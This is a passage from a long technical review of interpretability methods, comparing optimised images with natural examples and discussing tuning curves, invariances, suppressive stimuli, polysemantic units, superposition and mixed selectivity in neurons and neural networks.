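Elimination may also explain part of the gap between natural and optimised references, since low-activation photographs are probably easier to use for this than low-activation synthetic images. It can't explain the whole gap, because natural images still helped viewers more in the second experiment of Borowski and colleagues when only high-activation references were shown.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that viewers could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They tested features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the last layer of each of six vision transformers. For each feature, a viewer saw a MACO image and nine natural examples, each with a heatmap of where the feature was active. In one task, the viewer clicked where the feature would be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence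 from 1 to 5.

The score for a click depends on how active the feature is there compared with the rest of the photograph. A click on a pixel with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active pixel scores 100. Between these, the score rises with the pixel's rank among all the pixels. For example, if the average activation is higher than that of 70% of pixels, a click on a pixel more active than 85% of them scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100. Without this adjustment, random clicks would score differently on features with small active areas and features with large ones.

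A program scored each description for plausibility by comparing it with the active parts of the natural examples. A description of some other feature would score 0.19 on average. Another program measured agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the six networks learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images without class labels. All the networks are about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

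| Network | Training | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

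All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the networks classified photographs, divided them into regions or grouped the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent, but six networks are too few to establish that, because only very strong correlations would be significant. The correlations for the first two tasks were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so the results are compatible with the moderate negative correlation found across 835 networks with the automated measure.

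The strongest predictor of a network's scores was how spatially concentrated its features were. Viewers can point at and name what a feature responds to when it is active in one small area, but when it is active over much of the picture, they have to guess what all those areas have in common.

Viewers always saw the MACO image together with the photographs and heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers often present optimised images and natural examples together, but in the 2021 covering task a mixture did no better than either kind alone.

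### What natural examples leave out

Natural examples have strengths besides their scores. They need no image prior, so they can't contain an object that only the prior introduced. They are also real inputs with real activations, and people are used to looking at photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that this familiarity explains why, in their covering task, viewers who saw ordinary photographs agreed with one another more than viewers who saw only optimised images.

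The main weakness of natural examples, as Rust and Movshon argued for experiments on neurons, is that they contain other features besides the one that causes the response. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so an eye unit and a dog-face unit could have the same top photographs. Adding more photographs doesn't help if the two features appear together in all of them.

An optimised image can separate features that occur together in photographs. Suppose a unit's response equals e, the amount of eye in the image, and doesn't depend on h, the amount of fur. In photographs e and h rise together, so the nine that activate the unit most contain a lot of both. The gradient with respect to e and h is (1, 0), so a search that starts from noise adds eyes but not fur. The result might be a field of eyes with no dog. If the unit responded to whole dog faces, the search would add the fur and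 muzzle as well. However, a strong image prior can add fur even when the unit doesn't respond to it.

A researcher can also separate the two by editing a photograph, for example by covering the eyes and measuring the activation again. This keeps most of the photograph natural, but the researcher has to think of covering the eyes. Covering every position in turn with a square, as in the 2021 experiment, avoids having to guess what to cover, but it can only show which area matters. If the same square covers the eyes and the fur around them, the researcher can't separate their effects.

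Natural examples also usually come from the top of a unit's activation range. Nine photographs out of 50,000 are about 0.02% of the collection, and the harder trials in the 2023 experiment show that viewers learn little from them about photographs that activate the unit less. The problem is worse for optimised images, which can activate a unit more than any photograph does. It is easy to fix with photographs, because the researcher already has the activation for every one and can show a selection from the whole range.

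The third weakness is that a search can find only what the dataset contains. Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues showed the effect in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. They searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated a given neuron. Within one dataset, the top sentences often shared an obvious theme, and a researcher who stopped there would have named the neuron after it. In another dataset, the top sentences for the same neuron had a different theme. The same thing happened with weighted combinations of neurons.

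Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 for song titles, 8 for lists of dates and 7 for questions about software. A collection of questions from a website may contain no song titles or lists of dates, so the sentences that activate the neuron most would all be about software. These sentences do activate the neuron and share a real pattern, but the label "software questions" is still wrong. They recommend testing such labels on several datasets.

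Optimisation doesn't depend on a dataset in this way, and might find the song titles even if no dataset contained them. But optimised text is often unreadable, so this advantage is harder to use in language models, where Bolukbasi and colleagues found the problem. A single optimised input would also show only the strongest of the three themes.

### Finding faults instead of predicting responses

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research from November 2026, distinguishes two measures of how much an explanation helps people. Explanation utility is the increase in the share of correct predictions when people have the explanation. In the covering task, it was 7 points for optimised images. Debugging utility is the increase in the share of a model's errors that people fix.

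The experiments comparing optimised images with photographs measure only how well people predict a unit's responses, not how well they find faults in a network. Optimised images might help more with finding faults, because a fault can involve an input that is missing from the researcher's dataset. Suppose a unit in a medical classifier responds strongly to one hospital's stamp on a scan. If the researcher's scans all come from other hospitals, no natural example will show the stamp, but an optimised image might. An experimenter could test this by planting such faults in a network and counting how many people find with each kind of image.

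The viewers also had much less time and freedom than researchers do. In the covering task, they typically spent 4 to 9 seconds on a trial and couldn't ask for another picture. A researcher can spend days on one unit, look at both kinds of image and edit a photograph to test a guess. The scores are therefore a better guide to which kind of image to show someone first than to what a patient researcher could learn from either.

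## What the best stimulus leaves out of a unit's tuning

A best stimulus is a single point on a unit's tuning, so it doesn't show how the response falls off around that point or what happens at the bottom of the range. Zimmermann's group found that people who have studied a unit's top photographs often can't predict how it responds to less extreme ones.

### The peak and the slope

A neuron that fires most to vertical lines may be poor at distinguishing a vertical line from one tilted by 5 degrees, because its firing rate hardly changes near the top of its tuning curve. Fisher information measures this. It gives the precision with which an ideal observer could estimate the stimulus from the neuron's spikes. Neuroscientists often assume that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they vary from trial to trial with a variance equal to their mean. For such a neuron, the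 Fisher information in one second of spikes is

I(θ) = f′(θ)² / f(θ)

where θ is the stimulus, f(θ) the mean firing rate and f′(θ) the slope of the tuning curve. A steep slope helps because similar stimuli then produce different rates. Dividing by f(θ) accounts for the noise. At the peak the slope is zero, so the Fisher information is zero too.

Take a neuron with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curve, a peak of 50 spikes per second, a width of 20 degrees and no baseline firing:

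f(θ) = 50 exp(−θ² / (2 × 20²))

I(θ) = θ² f(θ) / 20⁴

As θ moves away from the peak, θ² grows and f(θ) shrinks. Their product is largest at √2 × 20, or about 28 degrees, where the neuron fires 18 spikes per second. The Fisher information there is 0.092 per square degree, so no unbiased estimate from one second of spikes can have a standard deviation below 1/√0.092, or about 3.3 degrees. The curve is steepest at 20 degrees, but the neuron also fires more there, so its spike count is noisier.

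The same small turn of the stimulus is much easier to detect away from the neuron's peak than near it. Turning the stimulus from 0 to 5 degrees lowers the expected count from 50 spikes to 48.5, a drop of about a fifth of the usual variation between trials. Turning it from 25 to 30 degrees lowers the expected count from 22.9 to 16.2, a drop of about one and a half times the usual variation. However, the neuron fires just as much at −28 degrees as at 28, so the observer needs another neuron to tell which side of the peak the stimulus is on.

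Fisher information only covers distinctions between nearly identical stimuli. An animal may also need to know roughly what it is looking at, and high firing rates are useful for that. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, used a measure that includes both kinds of distinction. For each response r, they computed how much it reduces uncertainty about the stimulus:

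i(r) = H(θ) − H(θ | r)

Here H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If four orientations are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A response that only one of them can produce removes both bits, and a response that only two of them can produce, equally often, removes 1 bit. The information about a particular stimulus is the average of i(r) over the responses it evokes.

A model neuron with a tuning width of 30 degrees best encoded stimuli 37 degrees from its peak when noise was low, but best encoded the peak itself when there was four times as much noise. Noise makes a middling firing rate ambiguous, because it could have raised the response to a weak stimulus or lowered the response to a strong one, while a very high rate can come only from stimuli near the peak.

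Butts and Goldman found the same shift using measurements from real neurons. At the measured noise level, a cricket neuron that detects wind direction best encoded directions 67 degrees from its peak. Tripling the noise made the peak the best-encoded direction. For a V1 neuron with the average properties of one set of recordings, including 39 spikes at the peak, the best-encoded orientation was the peak. Tripling its firing rate, which makes Poisson noise smaller relative to the response, moved the best-encoded orientation to the slope, though the peak was encoded nearly as well. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* describes the same low-noise and high-noise regimes in later modelling.

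Whether a neuron is most informative at its peak or on its slope also depends on the task. The slope is best for distinguishing two directions 6 degrees apart, at every noise level Butts and Goldman tried, while the peak is best for distinguishing opposite directions. Other neurons matter too, because a population averages out some of the noise. In the cricket's group of four wind neurons, a single neuron contributed most at its peak only when the noise was five times the measured level, rather than three. Naming a neuron after its best stimulus is therefore most reasonable when its responses are noisy and the animal needs only a coarse judgement.

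An artificial unit gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, so these noise calculations don't apply to it directly. But among inputs of the same length, its activation also barely changes near the optimum, so it gives later layers little information about small differences between near-optimal inputs.

### The neighbourhood of an optimum

The flat top of a tuning curve also means that a unit tolerates some changes to its best stimulus. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, developed a way to find these changes for units with the form

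g(x) = ½ xᵀHx + bᵀx + c

The matrix H weights products of pairs of pixels, b weights single pixels, and c is a constant. The energy model of a complex cell is a special case.

A peak usually has no strict invariance, because every step away from it lowers the response. The energy model is an exception, since its best inputs form a circle. Invariances are common away from the peak. Among 256-pixel images of a fixed length, almost every image lies on a 254-dimensional surface of images that produce exactly the same response. Most of the changes that turn one of these images into another have no simple description. Someone who reports that a unit is invariant to rotation has picked out one such change because it is easy to name.

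Berkes and Wiskott therefore start at the peak and look for the directions in which the response falls most slowly. Consider a unit that reads three pixels:

g(x) = x₁² + 0.9x₂² + 0.1x₃²

Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0, 0) is a best input and produces a response of 1. Turning it by an angle α towards the second pixel gives a response of 1 − 0.1 sin² α, which is still 0.9 after a quarter turn. Turning it towards the third pixel gives 1 − 0.9 sin² α, which falls to about 0.8 after 28 degrees. Swapping the weights 0.9 and 0.1 would make the unit tolerate turns towards the third pixel instead of the second, but (1, 0, 0) would still be a best input, so a picture of it can't distinguish the two units.

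The method was tested on 50 model units trained on image sequences made by sliding, turning and zooming a window over photographs. One unit's best stimulus was a patch of stripes. A 90-degree turn in the direction that least affected the response shifted the stripes sideways and left the response at 99.6% of the maximum. Another direction tilted the stripes, and the response fell below 80% of the maximum after a turn of 55 degrees. (These angles measure the distance between two images, not the tilt of the stripes.) Other units still responded strongly when the size, position or curvature of the pattern changed.

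Every peak has some direction in which the response falls most slowly, so finding one proves little. Berkes and Wiskott therefore compared their units with 50,000 random functions whose outputs had the same mean and variance. They found that 28% of the directions were significantly flatter than chance, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three such directions. But the method describes only the immediate surroundings of one optimum, so it would miss a separate peak, such as the one for lion faces in CaffeNet's face unit.

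### Sets of different images that work almost equally well

Another approach is to search for many effective images at once and require them to differ. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) argues that the set of images that strongly excite a unit reveals more about its function than the single best image. In the image classifier VGG-19, this search found a lot of invariance even in fairly early layers. Repeating the ordinary search starting from different random images had missed it.

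Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, applied the idea to neurons. Like Walker and Sinz, they used digital twins of mouse V1 neurons to find the best image x* for each neuron, this time in 14 mice. They then synthesised 20 more images for each neuron under this rule:

make x₁ … x₂₀ as different as possible, with every f(xᵢ) ≥ 0.85 f(x*)

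They measured the difference between images pixel by pixel. As expected, the images for a simulated simple cell were almost identical, and those for a simulated complex cell had stripes in different positions. Real neurons covered the whole range between the two.

Many neurons had an invariance that neither textbook model predicts. One part of the receptive field required a particular pattern in a particular place, while the other responded to a texture and tolerated shifts in it. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built new images for each neuron by combining a fixed piece of its best image with a randomly chosen piece of a texture optimised for the rest of the field. As an alternative, they filled the whole field with pieces of a single texture.

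The researchers then showed the mice all these images while recording from the same neurons. On average, the 20 varied images drew 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the 85% the twin predicted. The table gives the responses to the other images as a share of the response to the varied ones.

| Images | Recorded response |
|---|---|
| Fixed piece plus shifting texture | 86% |
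| Natural patches similar to the best image | 63% |
| Best image altered in random directions | 55% |
| Shifting texture over the whole field | 31% |

The altered images and natural patches were closer to the best image, pixel for pixel, than any of the varied images were, yet they excited the neurons less. So the neurons' tolerance depended on what kind of change was made, not just on its size. The differences between the varied images were also reflected in the activity of the mouse's V1. From the recorded population's activity, a simple classifier identified which of two varied images had been on the screen about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

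For most of the tests in live animals, the researchers chose neurons with unusually varied images, but a check on randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. The researchers include Walker and Sinz, whose 2019 study had found few obvious invariances in neurons that a single linear filter predicted well. They also chose the 85% limit, and a lower one would let the images differ more.

Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help separate objects from their backgrounds. They ran more than a million crops from photographs of birds through the twins. In the crops that excited a neuron most, the bird's outline tended to follow the border between the two parts of the receptive field. The shifting part usually preferred finer detail. When they replaced bird and background with stripes, 99.1% of the neurons preferred a crop that contained a boundary to one with uniform stripes. These last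 results come only from the twins, and they don't show that a mouse uses the neurons to find boundaries.

A single optimised image for such a neuron would show a fixed pattern next to a piece of texture, but a viewer could not tell from the image that only the pattern has to stay in place.

### The images that excite a neuron least

All 20 of those images come from near the top of a neuron's range. The same kind of search can also find the image that produces the smallest response. Berkes and Wiskott found that, for their model units, this worst stimulus was usually a clear pattern too, often a patch of stripes. If a unit simply ignored everything except its preferred feature, its worst stimulus would have no particular structure.

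Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for such patterns in the macaque brain. They analysed recordings from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, using two monkeys for each area. In each trial, the monkey kept its eyes on a small dot for about two seconds while 15 images appeared for 120 milliseconds each. A session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images, plus a small set that the researchers repeated 20 to 50 times to average out noise.

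They trained digital twins based on existing image classifiers and dropped the neurons whose responses the twins predicted badly, using the same threshold as *Letting the neural code speak*. This left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They then used the twins to predict each remaining neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.

Some neurons responded strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest, while others gave graded responses to most of them. To separate these groups, the researchers measured the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses, which is high when a few values lie far above the others. They called neurons with a skewness below 2 "non-sparse", a group that included 315 of the V1 neurons and 168 of the V4 neurons. The skewness values had no natural gap, so the cut-off is only for convenience.

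Non-sparse neurons tended to fire more than sparse ones while the monkey looked at a blank grey screen. This baseline makes suppression visible, because a neuron that fires 20 spikes per second at rest can drop to 5, while one that is nearly silent at rest can barely drop. Many artificial units have the same limitation. If a unit replaces negative totals with zero, every input with a negative total produces an activation of zero, so a researcher looking for the most suppressive input has to minimise the total before that step.

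For each non-sparse neuron, the researchers synthesised the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and also selected the most and least exciting photographs. They gave all the images the same overall contrast within the receptive field. In V1, the most exciting images contained oriented edges and stripes, as expected. The least exciting ones contained patterns that differed from these in orientation, width, position or texture. In V4, both sets contained more complex features, including curves, textures and combinations of colours. For example, one kind of contour might excite a V4 neuron, and a quite different texture might suppress it.

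Earlier experiments had shown suppression by laying a second pattern over a V1 cell's best stimulus, but the standard models don't predict the new patterns. When Karantzas and colleagues ran the search on a simulated simple cell, the least exciting photographs had the same orientation as the best ones, with the light and dark bands shifted. For a simulated complex cell, the least exciting photographs had nothing in common.

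The real neurons' least exciting photographs did resemble one another. Karantzas and colleagues measured this with DreamSim, the image-similarity program that Zimmermann's group had used in place of human viewers. A neuron's ten least exciting images were more alike than random images, and about as alike as its ten most exciting ones. This held for every non-sparse neuron in V4. In V1, the least exciting images were more alike than random images for 281 of the 315 neurons, and the most exciting images were for 293.

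### How much the two ends explain

If a neuron compares an image with two features, its response to any image should depend on the similarity to both. Karantzas and colleagues tested this in V4 with about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes, each an object with one texture on a background with another. They fitted the responses with a straight-line formula:

response ≈ a + b × s₊ + c × s₋

Here s₊ is the scene's similarity to the neuron's most exciting images and s₋ is its similarity to the least exciting ones. For many non-sparse neurons, the response rose with s₊ and fell with s₋. If a is 20, b is 30 and c is −25, two scenes that both have an s₊ of 0.4, but have s₋ values of 0.1 and 0.6, would produce responses of 29.5 and 17. Someone who knew only the most exciting images would expect the same response to both.

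The researchers reported R², the share of the variation in responses that the formula explains, averaged over neurons. As a control, they replaced both sets of anchor images with random ones.

| Anchor images | Non-sparse V4 neurons | Sparse V4 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least exciting | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Replacing either set alone also made the fit worse for non-sparse neurons, while only the most exciting images mattered for sparse ones. The images at the two ends of the range therefore help predict responses in the middle, but they leave more than three quarters of the variation unexplained for a typical non-sparse neuron. The fit was worse in V1, perhaps because DreamSim captures colours and textures better than the fine edges that V1 neurons respond to.

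These R² values, like most of the study's results, describe the twins' predictions rather than recorded spikes. For a narrower test against recordings, the researchers used images that they had shown repeatedly and kept out of training (75 for V1 and 150 for V4). For each neuron, they took the images that the twin ranked highest and lowest. Non-sparse neurons responded strongly to the highest-ranked image and below baseline to the lowest-ranked one. For sparse neurons, the twins reliably identified the best image, but the image they ranked lowest could fall almost anywhere when the images were ranked by recorded response.

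The monkeys never saw the synthesised images or the extreme photographs from the collection of 1.2 million. The researchers checked these images on separately trained models, which for V4 also had a different design. They too predicted extreme responses to the images, but they were trained on the same kind of recordings and could share some of the twins' errors. The recordings show that particular images push these neurons below their baseline, as the twins predict, but the evidence that a coherent second feature is responsible comes from the twins.

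The twins also predicted that images producing an extreme response in one neuron, whether high or low, would often produce an extreme response in others in the same area, including neurons in the other monkey. A feature that excites one neuron may therefore suppress another in the same area. The team found the same general pattern in recordings from three visual areas in eight mice, although the features were different.

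Karantzas and colleagues found no consistent relation between the feature that excites a neuron and the one that suppresses it, and they report that Gondur and colleagues reached the same conclusion from V4 recordings in 2025. If that is right, researchers can't infer the most suppressive image from the most exciting one and have to search for both. The study doesn't show how the suppression arises. It might come from inhibitory cells that connect directly to the neuron, or from earlier in the pathway. Contrast may also account for part of the effect, because images with the same overall contrast aren't necessarily equally strong for a nonlinear cell.

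Le Chang and Doris Tsao found in 2017 that face cells respond in proportion to a face's position along an axis in a space of possible faces with about 50 dimensions. A cell's response keeps rising along its axis, so the "best" face is only the most extreme one that the experimenter's stimuli allow. Describing the whole axis, including both ends, therefore captures the cell's tuning more accurately than a picture of the face at one end.

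### Different content at different activations

Researchers can measure a network unit's tuning much more completely than a neuron's. An early example is *Curve Detectors* (2020), in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of units in Inception V1 that respond to curves. They sampled photographs from the whole range of a unit's activation and sorted them by hand by content. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves at the orientation in the unit's optimised image. Weak activations were far more common and came from varied images, including imperfect curves, straight edges and pictures with no obvious curve.

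They also drew artificial curves and rotated them in small steps. Each unit's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, much like the tuning curve of a V1 cell, and different units in the family preferred different orientations. In this case the optimised image had given an accurate picture of the unit, but the other tests were needed to establish that. The mixture of stimuli at low activations matters less if a unit's strongest activations account for most of its influence, as seems to be true of neurons in language models.

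In other units, mid-range activations may represent a concept of their own. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language-model neurons represent different concepts at different levels of activation. Here, a "neuron" is an entry in the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next, not an entry in an MLP block's longer list. The researchers ran labelled texts through several models, including GPT-2 and a small version of Llama, and recorded each neuron's activations for each class of text. In one dataset of news articles, the classes are world, sports, business, and science and technology.

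A neuron's activations for a given class roughly followed a bell curve. In the neurons that responded most to a class, the curves for different classes had different centres. One Llama neuron was mainly associated with business. Articles near the centre of its business range were about shares and earnings, while those near the upper end combined business and technology, as in reports on sales of database software. A researcher who read only the articles with the highest activations might have taken it for a technology neuron.

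Haider and colleagues assign each class a range that extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of its mean:

range = μ ± 2.5σ

To test the idea, they tried to make a model fail on one class without harming its accuracy on the others. They either set a large share of the neurons in a late layer to zero for every text, or set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within the target class's range. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, first for the target class and then for the others. DBPedia is a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 classes.

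| Model and dataset | Whole neurons: target / others | Ranges only: target / others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 / 15.5 | 84.9 / 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 / 15.4 | 78.2 / 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 / 66.0 | 93.5 / 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 / 91.2 | 98.6 / 66.3 |

Restricting the change to a range hurt performance on the target class nearly as much as silencing whole neurons did, and hurt performance on the other classes less. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. In the news experiment, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0, but to 12.8 when the researchers silenced whole neurons. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes.

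Part of this advantage may come from silencing neurons less often. The ranges also don't separate the classes cleanly, since accuracy on Llama's other classes still fell by 48 points or more. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean covers nearly 99% of a bell curve, so two ranges overlap unless their means are far apart. Suppose class A has a mean activation of 0, class B has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The range for A runs from −2.5 to 2.5 and contains about 69% of the activations for B.

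In this example, a probability for each class would describe the neuron better than a range. If the two classes are equally common, an activation of 1 is equally likely to come from either. An activation of 2.5 is still within A's range, but the odds are about 20 to 1 that the text belongs to B.

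## Units that respond to several unrelated things

The Llama neuron that responded to business news also responded to technology news, a related subject. Other units, called polysemantic, respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in Inception V1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they don't think it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share.

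Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several different cases "multifaceted" and reserve "polysemantic" for units whose cases are unrelated, so someone has to judge which cases are related. For example, the Inception V1 units that respond to a dog's head whether it faces left or right are multifaceted but not polysemantic. Earlier layers detect the two directions in separate pathways that inhibit each other, and these units combine them.

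Polysemantic units make a network much harder to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, their single connection represents 25 possible links between meanings, which a researcher can't examine separately.

### What one image shows of two triggers

A simple example shows how a polysemantic unit can mislead a researcher. Suppose two numbers describe an image, the amount of cat face and the amount of car front, and the unit adds them:

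f = 1.0 × cat + 0.8 × car

As with any linear unit, the best input of length 1 is a scaled copy of the weights, here (0.78, 0.62), a blend of cat and car with a response of 1.28. The optimised image therefore shows an object that doesn't exist, and hardly any real photograph looks like it. If every photograph in a collection shows a cat or a car but never both, the clearest cat gives a response of 1.0 and the clearest car gives 0.8. Any photograph with a cat value above 0.8 outranks all the cars, so the top nine natural examples will probably all be cats and won't show that the unit also responds to cars.

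Now suppose the unit responds to whichever of the two is stronger:

f = max(cat, 0.8 × car)

The best input is a pure cat, (1, 0), which gives a response of 1.0, while the blend gives only 0.78. The optimised image and the top photographs now both show cats and no cars. A researcher who took this agreement as confirmation would call the unit a cat detector. In both examples, photographs sampled from the whole range of activation would reveal the cars.

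### Searching for the other triggers

Restarting the search from different inputs can find a second trigger if that trigger has its own peak. In the max unit, the gradient points towards the cat when the cat value is more than 0.8 times the car value, and towards the car otherwise. If the starting points are spread evenly between pure cat and pure car, 57% of the searches end at the cat and 43% at the car. Restarting doesn't help with the adding unit, because all its searches end at the same blend. Searches from different starting points often converge in real networks too.

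Another remedy is a diversity term, which optimises several images together and penalises them for looking alike. For two images, the search maximises

f(x₁) + f(x₂) − λ × similarity(x₁, x₂)

If identical images have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones have 0, two identical cats score 2 − λ on the max unit, and a cat with a car scores 1.8. The pair with the car therefore scores higher when λ is above 0.2. But if the unit responds only to cats, a λ above 1 gives a higher score to a cat paired with something the unit ignores than to two identical cats. The researcher therefore has to check the response to each image separately. Ding and colleagues' 85% minimum does this automatically, but here it would exclude the car, which reaches only 80%.

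Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, sort the natural examples into groups before optimising anything. They applied this method to CaffeNet's output units as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the unit's class.
2. Record the activations of a late layer for each photograph, a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Compress each list to two numbers, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
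4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
6. Run gradient ascent from each average image instead of from noise.

For the "grocery store" unit, the method produced images of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. For the "bow tie" unit, it produced images of ties on a white background, on people and on cats. Starting from one cluster also made the images more coherent, because the search no longer combined parts of a red pepper with parts of a green one.

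Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that most strongly activated each unit inside the network, and clustered them. They report that units in every layer have several facets, and that units in later layers have more. However, the method always returns as many images as the researcher asks for, so ten images don't prove that a unit has ten triggers. The method can also miss a trigger. If more than 1,000 photographs of cats activate a unit more strongly than any photograph of a car does, the clustering includes no cars.

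The starting images also affect the result. CaffeNet classified some of the "grocery store" images more confidently as figs or custard apples than as grocery stores. The clusters don't show whether a unit is polysemantic or multifaceted, because a person still has to decide whether the things in them belong together.

### How three features can share two units

Olah and colleagues found a possible reason for polysemantic units in the connections between two layers of Inception V1. One layer has a unit that responds to cars, with windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. This unit feeds into several units in the next layer that mainly seem to respond to dogs, rather than into another pure car unit. Because the network had already separated cars from other things before mixing them with dogs, Olah and colleagues didn't think the mixture came from difficulty in telling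 the two apart.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across shared units. If cars and dogs share units, later layers can still tell them apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to do this. Their networks compress a list of features x into a shorter list h, and then try to recover the original:

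h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a network has to store three features in two units. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, with b set to zero:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Tree | 0 | −1 |

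An image with only a cat gives activations of 0.87 and 0.5. To recover a feature, the network multiplies these activations by the feature's row in the table and adds the products. The result is 1 for cat, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for tree. ReLU replaces the negative values with 0, leaving 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. Unit 2 has the same activation for a cat as for a car, so someone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic, but the network can distinguish them by also using unit 1.

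The network makes errors when features occur together. When an image contains both a cat and a car, their effects on unit 1 cancel to 0 and unit 2 is at 1, so the network recovers both features at half strength. When all three features are present, both units are at 0 and the network recovers none of them.

The alternative is to give the cat and the car a unit each and leave out the tree, which causes a squared error of 1 whenever an image contains a tree. If each feature appears independently in 5% of images, the average squared error is 0.05 with separate units and about 0.004 with sharing. If each appears in half of all images, the errors are 0.50 and 0.56, so sharing is no longer better.

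Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two units on five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When the features were rarer, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU step never stored more features than it had units.

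Larger layers could benefit far more. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

These networks are tiny and trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results extend to real networks. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out that superposition implies polysemantic units, but that such units can also occur without it.

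### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists also study neurons that respond to several things at once. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to combinations of the picture, its place in the sequence and the task. Adding up the separate effects of these variables didn't explain the responses. Neuroscientists call this property nonlinear mixed selectivity.

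Neurons that respond to several unrelated things can make it easier for the cells that receive their signals to compute a decision. Suppose a monkey must press a lever for red under rule 1 and for green under rule 2. Neuron A fires for red, neuron B fires under rule 2, and neuron C fires only for red under rule 2.

| Situation | A | B | C | Press? | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
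| Red, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Green, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Red, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |

A downstream cell that adds its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold can't solve the task with only A and B as inputs. A and B must each be able to take the cell past the threshold alone, so together they will also take it past, when it should stay silent. Neuron C solves the problem by cancelling their combined input. A neuron that simply added A and B wouldn't help, because the downstream cell can already do that.

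*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) describes a further benefit: a population of such neurons can encode several variables with little interference.

An experimenter could identify the best stimulus for neuron C, red under rule 2, without learning that the neuron's function is to stop a response. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) go further and argue that the response of a neuron with mixed selectivity has no meaning by itself, because it is ambiguous without the activity of other neurons. The response of unit 2 in the superposition example is ambiguous in the same way. But superposition mixes features to fit more of them into the same number of units, which causes some interference, whereas neuron C is useful because it responds to a combination of color and rule.

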